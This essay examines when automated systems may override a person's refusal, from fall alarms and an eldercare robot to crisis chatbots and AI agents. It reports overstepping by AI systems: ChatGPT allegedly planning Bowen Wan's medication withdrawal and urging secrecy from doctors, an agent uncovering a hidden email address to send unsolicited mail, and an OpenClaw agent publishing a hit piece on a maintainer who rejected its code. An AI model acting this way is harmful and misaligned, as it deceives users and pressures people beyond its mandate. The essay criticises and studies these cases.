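If an unneeded call does 2 units of harm and a needed one does 100 units of good, the watch should call when the probability that the wearer needs help is above 2/102, or about 0.02. With this threshold, it calls for wearers who stay silent and does not call for those who say they are fine. Devices on sale behave roughly this way.

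If a needed call is worth 1,000, perhaps because these falls more often cause bleeding in the brain, the threshold drops to about 0.002. The probability that someone who says "I'm fine" needs help is still about 0.0028, which is now above the threshold, so the rule is to call an ambulance despite her answer. Calling for all 9,050 of these wearers brings a benefit of 25,000 and a harm of 18,050, and sends 361 unneeded ambulances for every needed one.

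The result also depends on who is wearing the watch. If younger wearers need help after only 1 percent of their falls and answer in the same way, "I'm fine" lowers the probability that they need help to about 0.0005, and the watch does not call even when a needed call is worth 1,000. The watch would then call for an 80-year-old but not for a 30-year-old, even if both refused help in the same words and with the same understanding.

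### Is a refusal only evidence?

In this calculation, "I'm fine" counts as another sensor reading. It changes the estimate of need, and a large enough benefit can always outweigh it. But an informed refusal has authority whether or not it is evidence that help is unnecessary. Ms B's doctors had to respect her refusal of the ventilator, even though refusing did not make her any less likely to die without it.

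Part of the difficulty comes from estimating what someone needs rather than what they want. Horvitz uses the probability that the user *wants* the service, and a "no" nearly settles that question. If a fall alarm estimated whether the wearer wanted an ambulance, her answer would usually settle it too. Designers still have a reason to consider need, because a head injury may confuse a wearer into not wanting help she would otherwise want.

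The designers could instead raise the penalty for calling against a refusal. If the penalty is 10 instead of 2 and a needed call is worth 1,000, the threshold rises to about 0.01 and the watch doesn't call when the wearer says "I'm fine". But if a needed call is worth 10,000, the threshold falls to about 0.001 and the watch calls despite the refusal. A large enough benefit will outweigh any penalty the designers set.

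Parry holds that a valid refusal rules out any appeal to the refused benefit, which suggests changing *B* instead. Setting *B* to zero raises the threshold to 1, so no estimate of need is high enough to justify a call. This makes the refusal a constraint, but only if it is valid.

Among the 25 injured wearers who say they are fine, some refusals are probably valid and others defective. Some wearers have a concussion, some tapped the wrong button, and others do not know that they are bleeding internally. These wearers resemble the man on Mill's unsafe bridge. But a woman who knows that she has probably broken her wrist, and would rather have her daughter drive her to the hospital, has made an informed refusal. Suppose that 10 of the 25 are like her. Calling an ambulance for them then counts as a harm, and only the other 15 count toward the benefit. If each needed call is worth 1,000, calling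 produces 15,000 in benefit and 18,070 in harm, so the watch should not call after all.

This is better, because the evidence now bears on whether the refusal is informed, but it still isn't a full constraint. If needed calls were worth 2,000, the watch would override the 10 informed refusals to reach the other 15 people. A doctor cannot dismiss Malette's card just because some other patients sign cards carelessly, and the same objection applies here. There must be some reason to doubt this wearer's answer, for example that she taps "I'm OK" and then lies motionless for several minutes. The makers could then have the watch prompt her again and call if she does not respond.

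Defenders of overriding "I'm fine" can point out that the wearer can still refuse treatment when the ambulance crew arrives. Overriding her answer is therefore much less serious than giving her blood against her will, and a milder step, such as messaging her daughter, would be even easier to justify. But an unwanted call sends strangers her location and brings them to her door, and she may have bought the watch on the understanding that she could cancel the call.

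Overriding refusals may also make people stop using the alarm. In the example, the watch already reaches 400 injured people who are silent, and overrides would add 25. If more than about 6 percent of wearers switched the alarm off in response, the watch would reach fewer injured people than it did without overrides.

Wearers could decide some of this in advance. Horvitz let LookOut's users set the values or the thresholds, and a watch could offer a similar choice. Someone who takes blood thinners might want her watch to call for help after any blow to the head, even if she says at the time that she is fine. The call would then follow her earlier decision, much as doctors could treat a suicidal patient who had asked them beforehand to treat her.

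### A robot that reminds patients to take medicine

A decade after Horvitz's paper, Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, programmed a robot to decide what to do when a patient refused help. They had presented their plans for an ethical eldercare system in *ETHEL* (2008). By 2010 their robot, a small humanoid called Nao, could find a patient, bring a medication and remind the patient to take it. If the patient refused, Nao could accept this, remind the patient again later, or email an overseer, usually a doctor. In *Robot Be Good*, published in Scientific American, they write that to their knowledge it was the first robot to base its actions on an ethical principle.

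The robot had duties to help the patient benefit from the medication, to prevent harm from missed doses, and to respect the patient's autonomy. The Andersons called these prima facie duties, meaning each is binding unless another overrides it. They assumed the patient was a competent adult. The robot could violate autonomy by reminding the patient too often or by notifying the overseer too soon.

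The overseer entered when the dose was due, how much harm missing it could do, and how long that harm would take to develop. Other entries gave the greatest benefit the drug could bring and how soon the patient would lose it. The robot used these entries to calculate how far each possible action satisfied or violated each duty, and it repeated the calculation as time passed. It might therefore accept a refusal at ten o'clock, issue another reminder at eleven, and send an email at noon.

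The Andersons used a machine-learning program to derive the principle for weighing the duties. They gave it a set of cases in which ethicists had judged one action to be right, and it searched for a general rule that fit them. Under the resulting rule, a robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare.

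A later paper by Anderson and Anderson, *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, gives a numerical version. Each action gets a score from −1 to +1 for preventing harm, from −2 to +2 for benefit, and from −1 to +1 for respecting autonomy. To decide whether to notify the overseer, the robot subtracts the scores for not notifying from the scores for notifying. It notifies if the difference is at least 1 for preventing harm or at least 3 for benefit. It may also notify when doing so lowers the autonomy score by at most 1 and does not do much worse on the other duties.

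When a patient has clearly refused, notifying scores −1 for autonomy and not notifying scores +1, a difference of −2. The example below applies the rule to three refused doses, using illustrative scores.

| What the patient loses by refusing | Harm difference | Benefit difference | Autonomy difference | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little comfort | 0 | 2 | −2 | Accepts the refusal |
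| A large benefit | 0 | 4 | −2 | Notifies the overseer |
| Protection from harm | 2 | 0 | −2 | Notifies the overseer |

Anderson and Anderson also imagine a more capable robot, ETHEL, in an assisted-living facility. It reminds a resident to take a drug that would make him more comfortable, but he is talking with someone and promises to take it later, which ETHEL accepts. By the next reminder, a doctor has warned that the resident will soon be in much pain without the drug. When the resident ignores the robot, it explains the problem, gets no answer and goes to find a nurse.

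The robot seems right to find the nurse, because the resident has only postponed the dose and then failed to answer. He may not have taken in the warning. If he had replied that he understood and preferred the pain to feeling drowsy, that would have been an informed refusal, but the robot would still have gone to the nurse because of the possible harm.

### Giving autonomy a score

The numerical rule gives the patient's refusal little weight. The conditions for preventing harm and for large benefits do not include autonomy, so once the harm difference reaches 1, the robot notifies the overseer no matter how well the patient understands the decision. Respect for autonomy protects the patient only when the robot predicts no harm and a modest benefit, which is when a refusal matters least.

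*Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (Hooker and Kim, 2018) quotes an earlier, more careful version of the principle, in which a health worker should challenge a decision only "if it isn't fully autonomous" and harm or a severe loss of benefit would follow. This is soft paternalism. The version in Scientific American omits the limit and assumes a competent patient, so it is closer to hard paternalism, though in a mild form, since the robot can only nag or report.

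The objection that a large enough benefit can outweigh any finite penalty also applies to scores for autonomy. Hooker and Kim imagine a company that gives false testimony to send an innocent manager to prison because this will raise its share price. If 10,000 people benefit by one point each, the violation of her autonomy must score −10,001 to rule out the false testimony. If only one shareholder benefits, −2 is enough. It is hard to see why the wrong done to her should depend on the number of shareholders.

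The Andersons could answer that their robot cares for one patient at a time and that its benefit score can't exceed 2. This answers the example of the manager, but it doesn't help the resident who prefers pain to drowsiness, because a harm difference of 1, the smallest difference possible under the rule, is enough to override his refusal.

The scores also come from the wrong person, the overseer, who enters the harm and the benefit but has nowhere to record how much the patient minds the side effects or why he refuses. Ms B's doctors made a similar mistake when they judged her decision by their own view of what she stood to lose. A robot could reduce this problem by asking the patient for his reasons and passing them to the nurse.

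Hooker and Kim also object to using ethicists' intuitions as training data. The answers in the Andersons' medication cases drew on Buchanan and Brock, whose view that riskier refusals require more decision-making capacity is disputed. A program trained on one side's answers will reproduce that side's view. The Andersons would not let a machine decide alone in cases where ethicists disagree. Hooker and Kim reply that declining to choose is also a choice. This is true of a fall alarm, because the wearer is left on the floor if the watch does not call for help.

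Someone could also drop autonomy as a separate duty. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* proposes that a care machine might have just one duty, to "satisfice expected welfare", meaning to secure a good enough expected outcome for people's well-being. This avoids weighing autonomy against benefit. But a refusal would then matter only if it affected welfare or gave evidence about it, so the rule would have the same trouble with an informed refusal as the fall alarm did.

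Hooker and Kim would make autonomy a limit on what the machine may do. In their account, people act on conditional plans, and an agent violates their autonomy by interfering with those plans. If a man plans to cross the street when no cars are coming, his plan does not include stepping in front of a car. Someone who pulls him out of its path after he fails to hear a warning therefore does not violate his autonomy. This account leads to Mill's conclusion about the bridge without giving the man's liberty a score.

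On the same account, telling a supervisor about a refused dose does not violate the patient's autonomy. He may dislike it, but it does not stop him from doing anything unless the facility then takes away a privilege he meant to use. This view of autonomy seems too narrow. A competent man can reasonably object when a machine in his room reports his private decisions, even if nobody forces him to swallow a pill. Parry's passerby with the rifle would not touch the man in the elevator either, and many people still think the shot would be wrong.

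Hooker and Kim offer a better answer, advance consent. A patient entering the facility could agree to let the robot report missed doses, and then a report would carry out an arrangement he had accepted. Staff must make sure he understands what will follow if he misses a dose, perhaps by talking it over with him instead of just handing him papers to sign, and he must have a realistic alternative. The last condition may be the hardest to meet, because a man whose only available room comes with the robot must either agree to the reports or have nowhere to live.

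## Chatbots and adults who refuse help

Unlike a patient who agrees to let a care robot report missed doses, Sophie Rottenberg had made no arrangement for the chatbot she confided in to report what she told it. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), Rottenberg, 29, had worked on public health policy in Washington. In the fall of 2024 she became anxious and then depressed, and moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York, who helped her find a therapist. She did not tell her parents or the therapist that she was thinking about suicide, but she did tell ChatGPT, which she had instructed to act as a therapist called Harry. She died by suicide in early February 2025. Months later, her best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation on Rottenberg's laptop.

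When Rottenberg mentioned suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT praised her courage and gave her a list of steps, including talking to a professional and calling 988, the American suicide and crisis line. It is unclear whether she called. ChatGPT refused twice to write her a suicide note, then wrote one the third time she asked. Her mother, Laura Reiley, said in an interview with Hepburn, host of the podcast CrisisTalk, that Rottenberg had told the chatbot she would kill herself after Thanksgiving. If she said so before the holiday, anyone who knew would have had about two months to act.

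Rottenberg saw a therapist and accepted her parents' support, so she was not refusing help in general. She kept one fact to herself, so nobody could offer help with it. Ms B, by contrast, refused the ventilator after hearing everything her doctors had to offer. Reiley believes her daughter was deeply ashamed of falling apart, and shame can keep someone from finding out what help there is.

Much of what ChatGPT failed to do didn't require Rottenberg's permission. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, would have talked about the suicidal thoughts first, asking when they had started that morning and what had happened just before. She would also have explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist. Reiley noticed that the chatbot never assessed how likely her daughter was to attempt suicide and never challenged her harsh view of herself. Rottenberg could have ended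 such a conversation whenever she liked.

Telling someone else would have been harder, because Rottenberg had not named anyone for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to contact. The chatbot could report anything it detected only to her.

### How Trusted Contact works

In May 2026, OpenAI began letting adults arrange such a contact beforehand. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the steps. The user nominates one adult, such as a friend or relative, in the settings. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. The feature stays off until someone accepts.

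Software then monitors the user's conversations for talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger. If it finds any, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify her contact and suggests ways for her to start a conversation with the contact herself. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the situation, which OpenAI aims to do within an hour in most cases. If the reviewers also see serious danger, ChatGPT sends the contact a short message that gives the general reason for concern and asks the contact to check in with her. The message includes nothing from the chat.

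The warning matters because it lets the user know what is about to happen. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says that if she hasn't received a warning, nobody will review the conversation for this purpose or notify her contact. That page mentions only suicide, whereas the May announcement referred to self-harm, so the company may have narrowed what triggers an alert.

OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises contacts to respect a person's wish not to talk if they believe she can stay safe, but to call emergency services if she may be in immediate danger. They have to judge this without having seen what she wrote. A woman who nominates her sister is therefore agreeing that her sister may be sent a message and may then decide to call emergency services, which could bring the police to her home. This is a good reason for users to talk to their contacts before adding them, as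 OpenAI recommends.

### Consent that the user can cancel

Trusted Contact relies on consent given in advance. Psychiatry has a stronger version, the Ulysses contract, named after the Greek hero who wanted to hear the Sirens sing. He had his sailors tie him to the mast and ordered them not to release him, however much he begged. A woman with bipolar disorder, for example, may know from experience that when she becomes manic she feels wonderful and refuses treatment. While well, she authorizes her doctors to treat her at that point even if she objects. Georgette Malette's card was different because she used it to refuse a treatment, and it applied when she could not speak.

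The main argument for such a contract is that the woman knows her illness better than anyone and made the decision while she was thinking clearly. But if she still has capacity when she objects, she can normally change her mind, and an old document seems a poor reason to stop her. If she has lost capacity, the law may let doctors treat her anyway, and the contract mostly adds evidence about what she wants.

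The contract therefore matters most early in an episode, when the woman with bipolar disorder could still pass a capacity test but already shows the signs she warned her doctors about. Margo's directive raised the same conflict between an earlier decision and present wishes, but Margo would never recover from dementia. The woman will probably recover from this episode, and can then say whether she still approves of the contract and cancel it if she does not.

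Trusted Contact allows much less than a Ulysses contract, because it leads to a message, not treatment. It also binds the user much less, because she can edit or remove her contact at any time, even during the crisis it was meant for. She gets the warning before reviewers decide whether to send the message, so she may be able to stop it by removing the contact, if removal takes effect at once. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that a user can also switch to another account with no contact.

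But letting users remove a contact immediately also protects people. A woman may have nominated her husband, then left him and come to fear him, and she needs to be able to remove him without explaining why. OpenAI's reviewers look for danger, and the published steps don't include a test of capacity, so the reviewers could not reliably tell a frightened impulse from a sensible change of mind.

One solution would be to let users choose, when they set up the feature, to have a contact's removal take effect a day later. This would be a very mild Ulysses contract. If a user had good reason to change her mind, the worst likely result would be one unwanted message, though even that could be serious for the woman who has left her husband. The company should therefore leave the delay off unless the user chooses it.

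### How few users hear about it

ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature, meant to help people in crisis, works only if users set it up beforehand, so it helps only those who know about it. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026), a reporter asked around and found that she, her editor and several other users had never seen an alert about the feature. A colleague then opened a new account, and ChatGPT did not mention it. When she asked about it directly, the chatbot first suggested that she was thinking of another app.

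This was an informal check of a few people, and the new user was talking to ChatGPT in voice mode, where the feature is not available. OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" but gave no figures. It also said that ChatGPT may suggest setting up a contact when a user types about suicidal thoughts and severe distress.

That is a poor moment to ask for advance consent, because the point of asking in advance is to ask while the person is well. Whiteside and her colleagues held focus groups with people who had lived with suicidal thoughts, and the participants wanted to choose a contact "while they were thinking clearly". Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, adds that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden. They may find it especially hard to ask someone to be their contact. Wilcox fears that users in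 distress could also be hurt if the person they nominate does not accept.

Wilcox would prefer to offer the feature to every user before any emergency, much as a doctor's office asks new patients for an emergency contact. This would also make it clearer whether a user without a contact had chosen not to nominate one. At present, such a user may have rejected the idea or never heard of it, like most people who were not wearing a PolyHeme bracelet.

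### Helplines, families and the police

When a user has not nominated a contact, a company can suggest a helpline, tell someone she knows, or call emergency services. Suggesting a helpline needs no consent, because she can ignore the suggestion. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), ChatGPT gives people at risk of self-harm the details of local crisis services, encourages them to contact professionals or loved ones, and in the most serious cases directs them to emergency help.

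The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, contains a similar minimum. Claude should point users to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk, whatever the business using Claude has instructed. When a legal activity endangers only the user, the constitution says Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally lean toward autonomy. A referral is compatible with both instructions because it leaves the decision with her.

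*what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), a page from the maker of a mental health app, lists two US state laws that require companion chatbots to have a crisis protocol, one in New York and one in California. Both laws center on referring the user to a crisis service.

A referral fails if the person ignores it, and some people do. Reiley thinks her daughter found the chatbot's advice easy to disregard because so much of it came as bullet points. In UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help*, Kelly Zuromski of Crisis Text Line, a support service, confirms that people have reached the service through chatbots. She adds that nobody yet knows how a chatbot should hand someone over to a human, or how well its recommendations work.

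Wilcox would like a trained 988 counselor to be able to join the chat. If ChatGPT asked the user first, this would still be an offer, and accepting it would take much less effort than calling. If the counselor read the conversation and joined without asking, a stranger would have learned the user's secret without her permission.

Telling the family goes further. OpenAI already does this for teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's, but not for adults who have nominated nobody. Rottenberg's case favors telling the family about as strongly as any could. Her parents loved her and lived with her, and her father was a psychologist who studied depression. But a company usually has no way of knowing what a user's family is like. A parent or husband may be the reason another user is in despair, and an alert could make her less safe. Nomination avoids this problem because the user chooses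 who is told.

OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it might refer imminent threats against other people to the police, but was not referring cases of self-harm because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. Its April 2026 statement makes the same distinction. Fox News reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested calling the authorities when young people talk seriously about suicide and the company cannot reach their parents.

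There is a good argument for calling an ambulance when a user writes that she has already harmed herself and then stops answering. She may be unconscious, in which case the reasoning behind the emergency doctrine would apply. But silence in a chat is much weaker evidence than silence after a hard fall, because people close chats all the time. The company may also not know where she is. If the police come, they may frighten her or take her to a hospital against her will, and she could be injured in the encounter.

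| Response to an adult in danger | When it makes most sense | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest a helpline | Almost always, since she can decline | Little, but she may ignore it |
| Message a contact she chose | She set it up while well | Some privacy, and worry for the contact if the alarm is false |
| Tell family without asking her | Someone close to her is known to be safe and able to help | A secret revealed, perhaps to the person she fears |
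| Call emergency services | She appears to have harmed herself and cannot answer | A police visit, possible detention, and fear of confiding again |

The number of people involved makes false alarms a serious problem. OpenAI estimated in the fall of 2025 that 0.15 percent of users have conversations in a given week that show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. NPR calculates that this would be more than 1.35 million people if ChatGPT has 900 million users. Reviewing one conversation from each of them every week would mean reading about 8,000 an hour, nonstop. Most of these people are probably not in immediate danger, so calling emergency services for all of them would lead to an enormous number of unneeded visits. Each would do more harm than an unneeded call from a watch, because it would reveal what someone had confided.

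Users who expect the chatbot to report them may also stop confiding in it. The harm depends on whom they would confide in instead. Chatterjee (2026), in *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis*, reports that Reiley does not believe ChatGPT caused the death of her daughter, Sophie. But Reiley thinks that without it, more of Sophie's distress would have shown in her relationships with real people, and that she might be alive today. If Reiley is right, the chatbot's privacy led Sophie to keep her distress from people who could have helped, and protecting that privacy is worth less than it seems.

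Other users may have nobody to tell. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that people are turning to chatbots because they feel they are a burden to those around them. If the chatbot could report them, some would probably keep quiet, and then they would not see a helpline number. Nobody knows which group is larger. This is a reason to expand the options that users choose for themselves before trying any that override their wishes.

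### What tests of crisis conversations found

A chatbot that talked with users better would also have less need to act without their knowledge, and tests from 2026 suggest that chatbots could improve a lot. For *DistressBench* (2026), a benchmark from Scale AI, licensed clinicians and crisis counselors wrote 718 conversations covering 23 kinds of situation involving suicide or self-harm. The researchers scored 25 leading models on how they handled these conversations.

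| What the model should do | Median score |
|---|---|
| Avoid moralizing | 98.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% |
| Give resources the person can act on | 70.3% |
| De-escalate | 46.0% |

The models were good at avoiding harm but much worse at giving help. Even the best one de-escalated the situation only 74.6 percent of the time. Questions like Whiteside's about what had happened that morning might help with de-escalation.

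*DistressBench* also found that models often recognized a crisis and then did too little about it. In 35.3 percent of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, it missed at least one resource the clinicians had specified. UA.News misreported this as models failing to direct people to help in about 35 percent of all the tests. That would be a worse result, because a model could miss a specified safety step and still have suggested a helpline.

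Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behavior, simulated more than 50,000 conversations. According to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before*, the researchers tested 77 model variants, and safety improved mostly in obvious crises. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that leading models were much less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly, but most were still too willing to help with farewell notes and similar writing when the user's distress should have been apparent. This is uncomfortably close to what happened when Rottenberg asked for a note the third time. ChatGPT could have declined to write it without overriding any refusal of hers.

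The models respond less well when danger is less obvious. The company mpathic tested six models with 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each, designed by 50 clinicians. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the models mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but struggled when risk appeared subtly or built up slowly. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* describes a study in *Nature Medicine* that tested nine chatbots in 810 simulated conversations, using 30 profiles of vulnerable users. In that study, risk also tended to build up over several turns rather than appear suddenly, though newer models did better.

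Models also respond very differently. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London invented a user named Lee, whose delusions grew over 116 turns of conversation. According to IBTimes UK, xAI's Grok encouraged Lee's suicide, while Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recognized the warning signs and tried to bring him back to reality.

Even a 116-turn conversation is much shorter than Rottenberg's 1,800 pages. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, so that ChatGPT might mention a hotline at first and give a harmful answer much later. Short tests are likely to miss this. The people in these conversations were also invented, so the results cannot show whether a better reply would lead a real person to call anyone.

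### Bowen Wan's medication

Trusted Contact probably would not have helped Bowen Wan, because it looks for signs of suicide and nothing in the published accounts suggests that she wanted to die. Wan, a 31-year-old Amazon software engineer on leave with severe epilepsy, died in February 2026. A higher dose of one of her drugs, lamotrigine, had reduced her seizures to a few a month, but she felt that it slowed her speech and thinking. Amazon then told her she would lose her job. To stay in the United States, she needed a new one by mid-February, so in January she asked ChatGPT about taking less lamotrigine. Her father pleaded with her by phone from China to listen to her doctor.

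Wan's parents sued OpenAI and Altman on October 27, 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, they allege that GPT-4o drew up a daily schedule that cut her epilepsy medication from a full dose to nothing in about 25 days. They also allege that it urged her to hide this from her doctors and praised her for refusing a blood test that could have revealed the change. The complaint cites the medical examiner in attributing her death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. No court has ruled on these claims, and OpenAI has not yet responded to them in court. Its spokesperson called the case heartbreaking and said that Wan had used a model the company has since discontinued.

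Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026) reports that The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT. According to the Times account, reprinted in The Indian Express, Wan expressed concern about the reduction at least 158 times. She described confusion, lost time and strange sensations like those of her earlier seizures. ChatGPT repeatedly reassured her, at one point explaining a lapse of consciousness as her brain's "low-power mode".

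If Wan was competent, she was entitled to stop taking lamotrigine, even if her only reason was to speak more clearly. A chatbot that respected her decision would have kept talking to her without treating her as incapable.

ChatGPT could also have informed her decision without taking it away from her. Her neurologist, Nicholas Poolos, told The New York Times that patients cleared to come off a seizure drug reduce it over months, so that doctors can see whether this provokes seizures. He would not have considered even a gradual reduction for her. ChatGPT could have explained the danger, told her that the lost time might be a seizure, and urged her to get medical help at once.

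If the allegations are true, ChatGPT instead encouraged Wan's decision and made it less informed. Cindy Werth refused blood after a doctor told her that her procedure was routine. Similarly, Wan kept reducing her dose after ChatGPT told her that her symptoms were harmless. She was like the man on Mill's bridge, except that she kept asking whether it was safe. Someone who asks 158 times has not decided to accept the risk, and a truthful answer might have changed her mind.

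Someone could defend the schedule as harm reduction, since a woman determined to stop her medication may cut her tablets with or without advice, and a gradual reduction may be safer than a sudden one. This argument is reasonable for some drugs and some patients, but it would call for the slowest plan she would accept, with clear instructions to get help if seizures returned. It cannot justify reassuring her when they seemed to have returned, or helping her hide the plan from the people who could have monitored it.

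Keeping the plan secret may have been especially harmful. Wan was free to decide what to tell her doctors, but ChatGPT reportedly told her that their advice came from "risk aversion" and praised her for the secrecy. Months earlier, Poolos had readily switched her antidepressant when she asked for one with fewer effects on her thinking. He might also have suggested something for her speech if she had told him how much it mattered to her.

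In the lawsuit, the family's lawyers base their legal argument on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for how its models should behave. They point out that users cannot override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but that the guidance against regulated medical advice has less authority. They argue that advice about medication deserved the same firm limit, and that OpenAI knew how to build one.

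A complete ban on discussing prescriptions would have ruled out the 25-day schedule. It might also have stopped ChatGPT from explaining why the schedule was dangerous, which is the information Wan most needed. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week, and many of them will be deciding whether to take something their doctors prescribed. A narrower limit would fit the allegations better, though Wan could still have stopped taking the tablets on her own. It would let the model explain risks and help a user write to her doctor, but not plan an unsupervised withdrawal from a drug that prevents seizures, explain away warning signs, or help her deceive the people treating her.

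## AI agents that help without being asked

Bowen Wan chose to talk to ChatGPT about her medication, but an AI agent can cause trouble for someone who never spoke to it. Agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or an email account, so they can contact strangers and offer to work for them. In December 2025, one agent sent an unwanted thank-you email to a well-known programmer. Less than two months later, another published an attack on a programmer who had turned down its work.

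### A thank-you email on Christmas Day

The nonprofit Sage runs an experiment called AI Village, in which AI agents have computers, a group chat and a shared goal. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's own record, reproduces the message that set the goal for the week of December 22. Ten agents were to do as many acts of kindness as they could, for a variety of people. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed they appreciated it.

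The agents mostly sent thank-you emails. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used the agents' logs to reconstruct how one email reached Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language and the UTF-8 system for encoding text. At 18:37 UTC on Christmas Day, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 logged that it had found Pike's address. It had added ".patch" to the link for a code change on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to reveal the author's email address. Six minutes later it logged that it had sent him six paragraphs about his career. Before marking the act complete, it checked that Gmail had confirmed the message was sent and that the "Sent" folder had gone from 58 items to 59.

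Pike posted the email on Bluesky with a string of obscenities and said he could not remember the last time he had been so angry. Much of his anger was about the AI industry's effects on the planet and society, so he might have minded the email less if he had a better opinion of the industry.

None of the agent's checks showed whether Pike was pleased. AI Digest's account of the week counts 157 acts by Christmas Day but only one confirmed warm reply, from a chair-caning business in Canada. A Claude model wrote the account, which carries a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. Two other prominent programmers complained. Dan Abramov wrote that spamming people was not a kindness, and Guido van Rossum, who created Python, wrote only "Stop." The next day, Adam Binksmith, the project's co-creator, told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first.

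The agents had stopped requiring proof that their help was appreciated and instead accepted proof that it was delivered. Keeping the original requirement would not have protected Pike, because he had to receive the email before anyone could learn that he did not want it. An agent can use a recipient's approval to decide whether to repeat an act, but approval given afterward comes too late to serve as permission for the first one.

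Binksmith told Willison that the emails had probably wasted little time, though he conceded that the project should have changed its instructions sooner. A month earlier, the project had reported that its Claude agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and game journalists within two weeks. Most contained errors or inventions, and most went to addresses the agents had made up. Willison thought the real fault was letting agents write to strangers without human review, whether or not the emails contained errors. A reviewer who looked only for mistakes might have approved the email to Pike, so reviewers would also have to consider whether he was likely to want it.

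### The code that Matplotlib turned down

Matplotlib is a free Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, says it is downloaded about 130 million times a month, in a post quoted by Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026). On February 10, 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change to Matplotlib's code. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software for setting up agents that can work with little supervision.

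The agent proposed replacing one command with a faster equivalent wherever this was safe. Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, a copy of the submission, cites tests in which the replacement cut running time by 24 and 36 percent, a saving of seven to nine millionths of a second.

Shambaugh closed the submission because Matplotlib requires a human who understands the change to take part in any new contribution. The project made this rule because maintainers were struggling to review a large amount of poor code from agents. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gives a further reason. He had found this improvement himself and spent longer testing and describing it than making it would have taken, but he left it undone so that a new programmer could learn by doing it. The agent could not have discovered this purpose by measuring how fast the code ran.

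The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh, according to Willison (2026). AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) records that the post accused him of bias and "gatekeeping" and made claims he disputes. The agent later published an apology. After further discussion, the maintainers decided that the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worthwhile, so they would not have accepted the code from a human either.

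The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. In the operator's account, which Shambaugh published, the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software. When it reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually told it to respond without asking first. The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but left the agent running for six days afterward.

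Nobody can verify this account. Shambaugh thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human was posing as an AI. The agent's GitHub records support the first explanation. Shambaugh used them to show that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. This makes it unlikely that a human did all the work by hand, but the operator could still have sent an instruction at any point.

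The agent's published instructions made trouble likely, regardless of who decided on the attack. They called it a "scientific programming God" and told it "Don't stand down" if it was right, but didn't cover what to do when a project declined its help.

### What the agents infringed

Nobody touched Pike or Shambaugh, so neither could complain of battery. But people also have a claim to control their own affairs, and this explains most of what went wrong at Matplotlib. The maintainers decide what goes into the library. The agent left that decision with them by submitting its code for review, although it ignored their policy and took some of their time. If it had inserted the change directly, it would have taken the decision away from them, even if the code had been excellent.

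An agent also needs permission to reorganize someone's files or spend their money, however sensible the result, because these things belong to that person. You would need permission to borrow an absent colleague's book for the same reason.

Publishing false accusations about Shambaugh would have been wrong even if he had never refused anything, but the attack also pressed him to accept the code he had refused. Lord Donaldson allowed relatives to argue forcefully with a patient as long as the final decision was hers. By that standard, the agent could have replied with reasons to reconsider the code. Instead, it gave Shambaugh a reason that had nothing to do with the code's quality, which was to protect his reputation. The pressure was real, since he estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side.

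Privacy matters more in Pike's case. AI Digest notes that the agent's method finds email addresses even when programmers have hidden them on their profiles. A programmer who hides an address has shown that he does not want every stranger to have it, even if a trick can still uncover it.

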